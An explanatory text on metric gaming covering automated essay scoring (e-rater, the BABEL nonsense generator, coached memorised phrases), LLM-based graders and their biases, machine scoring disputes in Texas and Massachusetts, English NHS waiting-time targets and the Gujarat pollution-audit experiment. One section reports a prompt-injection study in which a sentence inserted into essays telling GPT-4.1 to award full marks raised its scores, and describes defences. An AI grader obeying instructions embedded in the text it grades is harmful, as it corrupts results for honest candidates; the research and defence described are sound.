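A pupil writes a 400-word essay with eight errors and an average word length of 4.5 letters. The table shows the scores for this essay and three revisions.

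| Version | Words | Letters per word | Errors per 100 words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 400 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Faulty argument put right, same counts | 400 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 100 needless words cut | 300 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 200 words of padding added | 600 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 5.0 |

The padding consists of correct but empty sentences whose words average six letters. It adds 0.8 points for length and 0.4 for longer words. It also adds 0.2 for accuracy because the same eight errors are spread over more words. The two revisions a teacher would want gain nothing or lose points.

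*Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) found that human graders appeared to follow conditional rules rather than add up points for each feature. A grader might, for example, give an essay without an argument at most a 2, however many long words it contains. In a weighted sum that rewards long words, enough of them can make up for the missing argument.

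### Why agreement with human graders proved little

On ordinary essays, e-rater's scores agreed closely with human scores. Wendler and Bridgeman report that, across 113 topics for one of the two GRE essays, the correlation was 0.74 between two human graders and 0.79 between a human grader and the generic version of e-rater.

These figures come from essays written for human readers. In such essays, writers who use rare words and fill several pages also tend to argue well, so counting these features gives a fair guide to the quality of the argument. If pupils start writing for the software, they can use rare words and write at length without arguing well, and the relationship can break down in the way Goodhart described. Ordinary essays include very few of this kind, so a program can misgrade every one of them and still agree closely with human graders on average.

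ETS researchers knew that agreement with human graders was weak evidence of a scoring program's validity. Attali and Burstein point out that a program that measured only an essay's length would agree with human graders almost as well as the graders agree with each other, and they write that "clearly, such a system is not valid."

A better check is to compare scores with other evidence of how well the same people write, as researchers do with an audit test. ETS did this with about 1,700 prospective graduate students, who wrote GRE essays and submitted undergraduate coursework, which trained readers graded. The table gives the correlations Wendler and Bridgeman report between the essay scores and the coursework grades.

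| Who scored the GRE essays | Correlation with coursework grades |
|---|---|
| e-rater alone | 0.24 |
| One human grader | 0.31 |
| One human grader and e-rater | 0.33 |
| Two human graders | 0.38 |

E-rater's scores partly reflected writing ability, and when ETS combined them with a single human grader's score, the result was slightly better than the human score alone. E-rater on its own was the weakest measure. None of the students had any particular reason to write for the software, so the study could not show how accurate the scores would be if they did.

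### Repeated paragraphs and swapped words

In *Stumping E-Rater*, ETS researchers Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited professors of linguistics, students, testing specialists and others to deceive e-rater. They told the writers how an early version of the program worked, including the cue words it searched for, and asked each of them for some essays that would score higher than they deserved and some that would score lower. Two trained readers, who did not know what each writer was trying to do, also graded the essays.

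Twenty-seven people wrote 63 essays. Of the 30 that were meant to score too high, 26 did, 20 of them by at least a point. Only 10 of the 24 that were meant to score too low did. The most successful trick was to repeat paragraphs over and over. Rambling and faulty logic also worked if the writer used relevant words and complex sentences.

The next table shows how often two scores for an essay were within a point of each other, both for these essays and for the ordinary ones in the coursework study. The same researchers carried out both studies at about the same time.

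| Essays | Two human readers | e-rater and a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 93% |
| Written to mislead e-rater | 92% | about 65% |

The human readers still mostly agreed on how to score the trick essays, with a correlation of 0.82 between their scores. E-rater's scores had correlations of only 0.42 and 0.37 with theirs. ETS later added filters that sent repetitive and off-topic essays to human graders.

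Defenders of automated scoring could reply that ordinary candidates, without these writers' expertise and inside information, could not do the same. In *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)*, Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014) simulated a candidate memorising a list of impressive synonyms, which an ordinary candidate might manage. They used software to replace up to 5% of the words in real GRE essays with longer, rarer ones. Between 80 and 90% of the scores did not change. ETS also patented a general version of this test, which alters a set of answers according to a gaming strategy, scores them again and compares the results (Higgins, Bejar and colleagues, 2019).

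The finding is reassuring only about small numbers of word swaps. In the three-feature model, replacing 20 words out of 400 with words four letters longer raises the average word length by 0.2 letters and the score by 0.16. If the program reports whole numbers, and the scores before rounding are evenly spread, about 16% of essays would move up a point and 84% would not change. The weights are invented, so the match with the real result is a coincidence, but the example shows how most reported scores can stay the same even though every swap slightly raises the score before rounding.

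### BABEL

Les Perelman, a former director of writing programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted to test the claim that only expert writers could fool the software. In 2014 he and three undergraduates wrote the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, a program that generates meaningless essays from up to three keywords. It strings together long, rare words in mostly well-formed sentences, such as "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?"

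Perelman submitted the results to ETS's paid practice site for the GRE, where e-rater scored essays from 1 to 6. His web page, *BABEL Generator*, lists the scores of 38 essays.

| Score | Number of essays | Length in words |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 896 to 998 |
| 5 | 18 | 558 to 998 |
| 4 | 4 | 481 to 536 |

BABEL normally produced essays of about 500 words. To get longer ones, Perelman generated two from the same keywords and shuffled their paragraphs together. This raised the scores, although it cannot have improved the reasoning. The site declined to score one other essay, but only because its 1,071 words were over the limit. The automatic comments on the top-scoring essays included "articulates a clear and insightful position on the issue".

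The practice site had no human graders, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could have cheated on the GRE itself. When ETS published its 2014 volume, a person graded every GRE essay, and e-rater was only a check. If e-rater's rounded score differed from the human score, a second person graded the essay, and the final score came from the human graders alone. A nonsense essay would therefore have failed. The experiment does show what e-rater measured, and therefore how much the GRE depended on its human graders.

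### The ETS detector

ETS responded with its own study, *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018), which used BABEL to produce 106,239 essays on 100 topics from three kinds of exam. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5, and none triggered its existing warnings. The 2016 version, which had new features for grammar and coherence, gave more 3s, but Cahill and colleagues judged the scores "still much higher than deserved".

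They then built a detector using e-rater's own features. They trained it on about 165,000 essays, some from BABEL and some by real candidates, and it correctly classified all of another 41,260. They also ran it on 434,656 essays from real exams to see whether it would flag honest candidates. It flagged 90, about one in 4,800. (The paper's abstract gives 76, the count for just one of the five writing tasks.) Human graders had already given 89 of the 90 the lowest score or judged them unscorable.

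The same features can both reward nonsense and expose it. A linear formula gives more credit for rarer words without any upper limit, so BABEL's vocabulary earned very high marks. But a detector can learn that no real candidate writes like that. On e-rater's main measure of vocabulary, the scores of the BABEL essays and the real ones did not overlap.

Cahill and colleagues also tried a measure closer to meaning. They calculated how closely related the words in each essay were, based on how often words occur together in news articles. On most tasks, the words in the BABEL essays were much less closely related than those in real essays. The exception was a task in which candidates compared two sources, where the scores of BABEL and real essays overlapped considerably.

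In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) called the detector "a solution in search of a problem". Candidates can't run BABEL in an exam room, but they can memorise rare words and pad their sentences, and he thought the detector would almost certainly miss such essays. He added that the scoring formula still gave BABEL's essays moderate to high marks, though now with a warning.

The two sides agreed on much of this. Cahill and colleagues had written that candidates were unlikely to produce such extreme nonsense, and that essays mixing some nonsense with reasonable text might be harder to identify. They also noted that in high-stakes exams ETS normally sends an essay to expert graders when the human and machine scores are far apart, and discards the machine's score. Neither side measured how much a coached pupil gains. Researchers could test this directly by teaching padding to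 a randomly chosen half of a group of pupils, then comparing the machine's scores with those of human graders who did not know which pupils had been taught it.

### Memorised sentences

Some evidence of coaching comes from people who do it. In TOEFL Resources' *A few more e-rater notes*, a tutor explains how teachers prepare candidates for e-rater. A candidate memorises an opening such as "To begin with, ___ can improve our overall physical condition" and fills the gap with the question's topic, such as modern diets or the internet. A memorised general remark about health follows. Five or six such openings, on subjects such as careers and creativity, cover most questions. Used in two paragraphs, they make 15 to 20% of the essay perfect English that the candidate did not compose. The tutor recommends stopping there, because more memorised text raises the risk of an off-topic warning.

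According to ETS research that the tutor quotes, TOEFL averaged the human and machine scores unless they differed by at least 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 5. If a human grader gave an essay 3 and e-rater gave it 4, the candidate got 3.5. Referring large disagreements to people therefore stops essays like BABEL's but not the modest gains that a coached candidate hopes for. By 2020 the GRE had a similar rule, averaging the two scores when they closely agreed, according to the ETS web page that Perelman quotes.

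Coaching of this kind is older than the software. Perelman cites a 1983 account of a batch of Brooklyn College placement essays that used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order in paragraph after paragraph. The human readers noticed at once, but a program that counted such connectives as a sign of organisation would have given the essays higher scores for using them.

### Differences between groups

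For most groups of GRE candidates, human graders and e-rater gave almost the same average scores. The main exception was candidates from mainland China, whom e-rater scored 0.60 standard deviations higher than human graders did on one of the two GRE essays. Averaging the human and e-rater scores would have left half of that gap in the final score, and Wendler and Bridgeman present the gap as a reason to use e-rater only as a check on human scores.

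Perelman suggests that e-rater's failure to catch wrong or missing articles ("a" and "the") may have helped Mandarin speakers. That cannot be the whole explanation, because ETS found no such gap for Taiwan, where people also speak Mandarin. ETS's researchers suggested another possible cause, which is that coaching schools in mainland China have students memorise large chunks of text. A human grader may mark a memorised passage down for being slightly off the point, but e-rater would give it a high score because it is grammatical and well organised. Later ETS work also found that e-rater tended to overvalue long essays and was too lenient about grammar.

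African Americans received lower scores from e-rater than from human graders. Perelman thinks this is because the software is good at spotting non-standard verb forms, which some African Americans use, and bad at spotting other kinds of error. If so, mistakes that are easier for a computer to find would count for more. He does not test this explanation, and the gap alone does not show which scores are fairer. Ramineni and Williamson, who looked for the causes, considered that e-rater, the human graders or both might be at fault. They report that using e-rater only as a check had kept these differences from harming candidates' final GRE scores.

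### What candidates and pupils lost

An applicant who paid for coaching could gain marks over an equally good writer who had not. ETS told GRE candidates that the test mainly emphasised critical thinking and analytical writing, not grammar and mechanics. Perelman argues that poorer candidates would believe this and prepare accordingly, while richer ones would learn what the software counted. According to TOEFL Resources, ETS also licensed e-rater to a Chinese test-preparation site so that students there could practise cheaply on the program that would help grade them.

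Perelman's larger fear was that if software graded the important writing tests, teachers would have to drill pupils in word lists and inflated prose, a new form of teaching to the test. Style guides have told writers for a century to prefer short words and cut needless ones, but a pupil who follows that advice loses marks under the three-feature model. No study measured how much teaching changed in this way. If it did change, e-rater's scores would have gone up, so the damage would not have shown in them.

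Australia's government planned to use automated scoring for the writing part of its national school tests by 2020, but postponed the plan indefinitely after critics including Perelman objected. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can write, answer questions and grade, have since been replacing software that adds up a short list of features. Walsh and Ivan (2026) report in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* that the use of LLMs in automated scoring is rising. An LLM processes the whole essay in order, so nobody has to decide in advance what to count, but scoring differences between groups remain. The Hechinger Report describes a test in which GPT-4o scored Asian American pupils about 1.1 points lower than human graders did, and other groups about 0.9 points lower.

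## Essay scoring by language models

Neural networks trained on scored essays came after the programs that counted features and before the LLMs that are now replacing those programs. Each change of method blocked some tricks that had worked on e-rater but left others usable or created new ones.

### From counted features to written rubrics

A neural network turns the words of an essay into numbers, combines them through many layers of arithmetic and produces a score. During training, software compares these scores with human graders' scores and repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference. Nobody chooses the features, and word order can affect the score, which it hardly could in Page's programs. But the network still learns to reward whatever went with high marks in ordinary essays, which can include length. It also has far too many weights for anyone to work out what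 it rewards by reading them.

Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, tested a scorer of this kind, built on the older language model DeBERTa, and found it highly susceptible to duplicated text. According to Walsh and Ivan, including the whole answer twice raised its scores by an average of 0.93 points on a 1-to-6 scale. Repeated paragraphs had inflated e-rater's scores more than twenty years earlier.

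An LLM can grade essays without any scored essays to learn from. An exam board gives it the question, the essay and a rubric (a written description of what earns each mark) and asks for a score. The board can use the rubric to tell the model to give more weight to argument than to vocabulary, but the wording of the request also affects the scores in ways that are hard to predict. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, found that a full rubric improved agreement with human graders when models gave one overall mark. When models marked several qualities separately, agreement was usually lower with the full rubric than with a bare list of the qualities.

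Other developers use the LLM only to look for features, such as whether an answer proposes a way to settle a disagreement. They then weight each feature using a regression on human scores. People can again see what earns marks, and the features can be much closer to the construct than word length or commas, provided the LLM recognises them correctly.

### Agreement with human graders

Researchers usually report agreement as quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones:

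kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between two graders' scores) / (average squared gap expected from pairing the same scores at random)

A kappa of 1 means identical scores, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Unlike a correlation, kappa falls if one grader is consistently harsher. Suppose a machine scores every essay one point below a human grader whose scores have a standard deviation of one point. The correlation is 1, but kappa is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67.

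*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) compared six LLMs with two human graders on American school essays. The humans agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.72, but no LLM got above about 0.30 with either of them. Kucia and colleagues got 0.60 from a close relative of one of those LLMs on a newer collection of school essays. The same model got 0.32 on essays by English learners, which it had to score separately on six qualities, so a result from one exam is a poor guide to another. Newer or larger models did not reliably agree better with people in either study, though neither included the strongest models of 2026.

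LLMs also tend to avoid extreme marks. Mathew and colleagues found that the models generally scored weak essays higher than people did and strong essays lower. The University of Cambridge describes the same "central tendency bias" in AI marking of undergraduate work. When a human had marked essays at 75 out of 100, every AI system scored them several points lower on average. A student graded this way gains fewer marks by turning a good essay into an excellent one.

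In spring 2024, Estonia held trial runs of electronic national school-leaving exams, and two people graded each of 1,545 essays on nine criteria worth up to three points each. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, gave LLMs the same rubric, one criterion at a time. The table compares some of the models' totals, out of 27, with the human average.

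| School year and model | Average difference | Average size of error | Totals within the human range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9th, o4-mini | 0.00 | 2.68 | 68% |
| 9th, Gemini 1.5 Pro | −3.66 | 4.24 | 46% |
| 12th, Gemini 2 Flash | +1.73 | 3.35 | 55% |
| 12th, GPT-4.1 | +4.68 | 4.97 | 36% |

The human range is generous because its lower end is the sum of the lower of the two human marks on each criterion, and its upper end is the sum of the higher marks. Even so, 32% to 64% of the totals fell outside it, depending on the model, so the paper's concluding statement that the scores always stayed within that range is wrong.

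Nearly all of GPT-4.1's error on the twelfth-grade essays came from marking too leniently. An exam board could remove much of this error by marking a sample by hand and subtracting the average difference from the model's scores, as Kucia and colleagues recommend. Stronger instructions not to be lenient reduced the excess only from 4.68 points to 4.27.

People do not grade this exam very consistently either. In the real 2024 twelfth-grade exam, 8.5% of essays needed a third examiner because the first two gave marks that were too far apart, and 60% of the 96 appeals led to a higher mark.

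Counting features still helps to predict human marks. For punctuation and spelling, a regression on counted features matched the Estonian graders' marks more closely than the LLMs did, partly because it could give fractions of a point. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) cites a study in which adding counted features to a GPT model's scoring of TOEFL essays raised kappa from 0.39 to 0.62. Combining an LLM with counted features may improve agreement with people on ordinary essays, but candidates can then tailor their writing to those features again.

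### Altered answers to a judgement test

Close agreement with human scores on honest essays was weak evidence that e-rater measured good writing, and the same is true of an LLM. Walsh and Ivan tested an LLM-based scoring system by altering candidates' answers and scoring them again. The answers came from a situational judgement test, which measures skills such as collaboration rather than writing. It describes a situation, such as a quarrel between two students leading a project, and asks what they should have done. The LLM checked the answers for signs of the skills, and a regression weighted those signs to match human scores from 1 to 5.

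They altered 545 answers in various ways. In the table, *d* is roughly the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation.

| Change to the answers | Average score | d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | |
| Whole answer copied out again | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Sentence added naming the skill tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Scenario restated at the end | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Stock phrase added | 3.28 | 0.16 |
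| About 30% of characters altered | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| Answer moved to another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Answer moved to a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

Duplicating an answer lowered its score by 0.29 points here, whereas it had raised the score from the DeBERTa scorer by 0.93. The tests differed as well as the software. Human graders of school essays tend to give longer ones higher marks, so a scorer trained on those marks can learn to reward length, which is less likely with a judgement test.

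The stock phrase was a promise to act in a "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner", similar to the all-purpose sentences that TOEFL candidates memorise. Adding it raised the average score by 0.17 points. The spread of scores also narrowed, which suggests that weak answers gained most. Walsh and Ivan tried only one phrase, and a candidate who memorised several might gain more.

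Off-topic answers scored poorly, but those moved to another question on the same skill still averaged 2.38, and that average covers answers of every quality. A weak candidate might score higher with a memorised excellent answer on collaboration than with their own attempt at the question asked, but the experiment did not test this.

Both researchers work for Acuity Insights, the company that runs the test. They studied one system, using answers that averaged only 54 words. The test mainly gives students feedback, so they had little reason to look for tricks of their own.

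### Polished and machine-written essays

Walsh and Ivan designed their system to ignore polish, but LLMs that grade essays often reward it. Mathew and colleagues found that the models marked down long, well-developed essays for small errors that people overlooked, and scored short, thin essays that addressed the question higher than people did. With such a grader, a pupil gains less from padding but also has less reason to develop an argument. Kucia and colleagues cite earlier research in which LLMs that judged other kinds of text favoured longer answers, so LLMs are not always indifferent to length.

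Jadhav (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested style separately from content, using 180 constructed answers in three subjects and versions of them with grammar errors, informal language or non-native phrasing. Two LLMs gave the altered essays lower scores even when instructed not to penalise style. The changes made little difference to scores in mathematics and programming. Some of the essay penalty may be fair, since many writing tests measure grammar. But a grader that cannot ignore style when instructed to gives candidates a reason to spend time on polish instead of content.

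Candidates with access to a chatbot can produce polished prose with almost no effort. E-rater gave AI-written GRE essays higher scores than human graders did, and *AI-generated Essays* (2024) attributes this to the essays' nearly faultless language and shallow content. In Hao (2026), *AI-assisted Writing*, a research director at ETS notes that the problem mainly affects unsupervised assignments, because supervised exams can exclude such tools.

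LLM graders may have the same preference. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which LLM-based scoring tended to favour GPT-written text over human writing. Karjus and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 20 twelfth-grade essays to the exam's rubric and then grade them. It gave 19 of them full marks. Its average mark was 26.95 out of 27 for these essays and 18.2 for the pupils' essays. But no person graded the 20 essays, so they may simply have met the rubric very well.

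Human graders can also prefer machine-written essays. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three Korean language and literature majors scored 24 LLM essays and six student essays on a 100-point rubric. The LLM essays averaged 18.35 points higher. Correct spelling and a suitable level of formality accounted for 45% of the gap. The student essays scored highest or tied for highest on both creativity criteria. The size of the gap is very uncertain because there were only six student essays. Still, the result suggests that some of the preference comes from rubrics that give many points for things LLMs do easily, and that replacing the machine grader with a person would not remove that part.

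### Instructions inserted into essays

An LLM receives its grading instructions and the essay as one piece of text, so a sentence in the essay that instructs the grader can change the score. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. Earlier programs that counted features didn't have this weakness, because they would only have counted the sentence's words.

Karjus and colleagues took 100 ninth-grade essays, added an instruction to award full marks, and had GPT-4.1 grade them without any protection against such instructions. Scores rose by an average of 6.43 points, almost a quarter of the 27-point scale, with gains ranging from 2 to 16 points.

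Exam boards can defend against this by marking where the essay begins and ends in the grading prompt, and instructing the model to treat everything in between as text to grade and never as orders. Researchers are also developing technical methods of keeping instructions and essay text apart. A person who read the essay would probably notice the inserted sentence, but this defence depends on how many essays people read. If they check a random 10%, they will miss about nine out of ten essays with such a sentence. Karjus and colleagues did not measure how well any of these defences work.

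### Machine scoring in public exams

Several American states already score most of their pupils' essays by machine, though not necessarily with LLMs. Texas introduced an automated engine for its STAAR tests in December 2023. The state trains it on about 3,000 human-scored essays, and officials told The Austin Chronicle that it is not generative AI like ChatGPT. Scoring everything by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. The table is based on the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) and the Massachusetts education department's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*.

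| Test | Who gives the first score | Essays that a person scores |
|---|---|---|
| STAAR, English version | machine | at least 25% |
| STAAR, Spanish version | person | all |
| MCAS, grades 3–8 | machine | 10%, plus any the machine cannot score |
| MCAS, grade 10 | machine and person | all |

In New Jersey, machines alone scored about 90% of essays in the year before the state introduced a new test, according to a state spokesman cited by the newsletter ClassCloud. In the EU, the AI Act treats exam grading as a high-risk use that needs human oversight. Karjus and colleagues interpret this as ruling out fully automated grading of high-stakes exams.

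Texas selects some essays for human scoring because its scoring engine flags them, rather than at random. The engine flags answers that are mostly duplicated text, seem off-topic, use unfamiliar words or fall on the border between two scores. The human score is the one that counts, so copying paragraphs should not raise a score, but padding an answer with new, relevant sentences might not trigger a flag.

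In 2025 a technical fault in Massachusetts caused about 1,400 of 750,000 essays to be scored incorrectly, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com report. A teacher in Lowell noticed the problem after one of her school's essays received zero out of seven. A district official reread the essay and gave it six. If the 10% of essays checked by people were chosen at random, they would have included about 140 of the affected essays, but the department said it learned of the fault while districts were reviewing their preliminary results. This was a scoring error rather than gaming, because nobody had written those essays to exploit the software.

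### Disputed scores in Texas

According to Texas AFT, a teachers' union, about 8 in 10 written answers on one high school English exam scored zero in the autumn round of Texas's STAAR tests, the first scored by machine, compared with about a quarter in a spring round scored by people. The state replied that many of the autumn students were retaking a test they had failed. School districts challenged automated scoring in court and lost in July 2025. The chief justice wrote that a rescore can show whether the machine and a human grader agreed, but not necessarily which was right, according to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025).

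Texas districts can ask for a person to rescore a test. They made 2,758 such requests for reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026). The 2026 reviews raised more than 13,300 scores. People had given the original score in 42% of those cases, so the software was not responsible for all the low scores. People score only about a quarter of answers, but the 42% figure does not show that they grade worse than the software, because they get the borderline cases and districts choose which tests to submit.

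A review can raise a score but never lower it. Suppose a second scorer, no more generous than the first, would raise 20% of scores, lower 20% and leave the rest alone. The original scores would be right on average, but 20% of reviews would still lead to a higher score. In 2026 about 21% of review requests did so, and ordinary disagreement between scorers could explain many of those increases. Such disagreement does not explain the results of Dallas's third-grade tests in 2025 well. Of about 450 tests that the district submitted for review, 85% came back with higher scores, nearly 40% of them by at least four points out of ten. Something had probably gone wrong with the scoring in that grade.

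The review rules also give districts a way to improve their ratings. Texas rates schools on how many pupils reach certain levels, and it now automatically rescores essays from pupils one point below the next level. Like New York's old rule of re-marking near misses on the Regents exams, this corrects only mistakes that kept pupils below a level. One district responded by requesting rescores for pupils who were two points short. Another, Northside, used "internal modeling" to choose which schools' tests to submit, according to KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026). A third requested none after working out that it would not benefit.

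A review costs the district $50 if the score stays the same. Dallas submitted more than 5,100 tests in 2026 and 34% of the scores rose, so it would have owed about $168,000 for the rest. Dallas estimated that these reviews and the automatic ones together raised the ratings of five schools. Each higher score may be fair to the pupil who got it, but a school can overtake another whose pupils write just as well if only the first school's district pays for reviews. A Dallas principal doubted that parents at his school, most of whom have low incomes, would risk $50 of their own on a review.

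Some teachers have begun to prepare pupils to write for the scoring engine, though none of these disputes is about that. One in Austin told The Austin Chronicle that she had used AI to give feedback on a practice essay because that was "who's going to be your evaluator". A chatbot's feedback may not match what the state's engine scores highly, so the practice may not have helped much. If coaching works, appeals are unlikely to reveal it, because schools and parents ask for a review when a score looks too low and have no reason to report one that looks too high.

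## Whether targets still help, and what has reduced gaming

A target can be worthwhile even if people game it. The four-hour limit in English emergency departments appears to have saved lives while also causing needless admissions. Judging a target means estimating what would have happened without it. The United Kingdom makes this possible because its four countries ran their health services separately after 1999, and only England combined published star ratings with a threat to managers' jobs.

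### England and its neighbours

In March 2003 English hospitals reported almost no patients who had waited more than 12 months for admission. The share was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, according to Bevan and Hood. According to a second Bevan and Hood article, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006), the number of people in England who had waited more than a year fell from 67,000 in March 1998 to 24 in March 2005. Wales set its ambulance service the same eight-minute target as England, but with much weaker consequences for failure. From 2001 to 2004 the Welsh service reached about 50% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes, instead of the required 75%.

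The hospitals reported these figures themselves. The Audit Commission, which then audited NHS spending in England, spot-checked 41 trusts in 2002. It found errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them and deliberate misreporting at three. After checks at 55 trusts, it concluded that the errors were too small to undermine the national trends. The Scottish figure is less reliable, because Bevan later wrote that Scotland's published waiting times were not comparable with those of the other countries.

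Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, used individual patient records from England and Scotland instead of the published figures. England cut its maximum wait for a planned admission from 18 months in March 2001 to 9 months in March 2004. Scotland kept a 12-month limit for most of that time but did not publish each hospital's results or punish managers. The researchers estimated the effect of the targets by subtracting the change in Scotland's waits from the change in England's after the targets began. Dee and Jacob compared American states in a similar way to judge No Child Left Behind.

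By this estimate, the targets shortened the average wait by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait by 55 days. The median wait did not change significantly.

More than half of the 55 days came from waits getting longer in Scotland. The regression implies that the English figure fell by roughly 20 days while the Scottish one rose by roughly 35. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that English waits would also have lengthened without targets. That is plausible, because waits in the two countries had followed much the same trend before 1999, and waits also lengthened in Wales and Northern Ireland afterwards.

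Propper and colleagues also looked for signs that hospitals had met the targets at other patients' expense.

| Possible distortion | Sign to look for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neglecting emergencies | Fewer emergency admissions | No significant change |
| Sending patients home early | Shorter stays | No significant change |
| Keeping people off the list | Fewer additions to it | 8% more additions |
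| Giving worse care | More deaths within 30 days | Fewer deaths overall, and no significant change among emergencies |
| Treating long waiters before sicker patients | More complications on admission | No increase |
| Taking patients off the list | More removals where a breach was near | More removals |

For the last check, they compared English hospitals with one another, using the share of waiting patients who would breach the target unless treated that quarter. When this share rose by one percentage point, a typical hospital admitted about 40 more patients a quarter. List manipulation also rose, but by less. The hospital removed about 14 more patients from the list and suspended about 8 more, which stopped the count of their waiting time.

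Death rates were no higher at hospitals under more pressure, so Propper and colleagues concluded that the removals were probably harmless. They acknowledged that their measures covered only treated patients, and that some people taken off the list may have had no hospital treatment. Death rates also could not have shown that patients in Bristol lost their sight.

### The argument between Bevan and Gubb

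In 2009 the *British Medical Journal* published two answers to the question *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* James Gubb, of the think tank Civitas, answered yes (Gubb, 2009). He argued that the health service's worst problems, such as poor teamwork and communication, came from its systems and culture, and that targets had made them worse. "If you treat people like knaves and pawns ..." he wrote. He preferred "lean" management, in which an organisation redesigns how its work is done, as Toyota did in its factories.

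In a reply under the same title, Bevan (2009) called Labour's regime "the worst system ever invented, except for all the others". He argued that hospitals with long waiting lists had previously received extra money, which rewarded failure. He saw gaming as a sign that managers were taking the targets seriously, and wanted audits and random checks to limit it. Bevan had led the health inspectorate's work on the star ratings, so he was not a neutral judge.

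Wales is a problem for Gubb's argument, because managers there faced little threat and patients waited longer. But waits in Wales and Northern Ireland fell sharply after 2003, without star ratings. Bevan and Hood suggest that England's example put pressure on the other countries, which is possible but untested. Bevan also cites a five-country study that linked England's progress to large funding increases as well as to targets. The Nuffield Trust reports that by 2015 performance on the four-hour target had dipped below 90%, although the target was still in force.

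The evidence supports Bevan on long waits, which the targets measured. There is much less evidence about the communication and teamwork that concerned Gubb.

### The Gujarat experiment

Bevan's remedy was to check the data, and researchers have tested a version of it on factories in Gujarat, India. From 1996, highly polluting plants had to submit a yearly audit, for which an outside firm visited three times to measure the pollution. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported high readings risked losing the client. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile mill, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

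Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test another arrangement on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half of the plants at random and changed four things for them:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
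3. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to remeasure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

They calculated accuracy from

error = (auditor's reading − backcheck reading) / standard deviation of backcheck readings

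and averaged it over the pollutants. A negative average means that the auditor reported too little pollution. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also remeasured pollution at some plants still under the old system, without warning their auditors.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
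| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Average error, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |

Under the old system, auditors invented readings just inside the limit, where they would attract little attention. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Firms that audited plants under both systems reported more pollution at those under the new rules, so the drop cannot be explained by more honest auditors taking the better-paid work.

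About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower where the new system had applied. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network behind the trial, puts the fall at 28% and reports it for both air and water. In the paper, the fall in water pollution is clear, but the fall in air pollution is small and could be due to chance. The overall reduction also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants, and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their readings are capped.

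The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator punishing plants most severely when they were far over the limit. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. Honest reports would probably have done little to reduce air or water pollution if nobody had been willing to act on them.

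The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody checked the readings, a plant could offer a bribe larger than even a good fee, and checks alone would still leave auditors with a reason to seek a reputation for leniency.

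Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 and put them into force in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. India's national government issued its own audit rules in August 2025, which also assign auditors at random, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that auditing in India will also need pooled fees and repeat audits by regulators. The Gujarat results support that view, since they give no evidence that random assignment works by itself.

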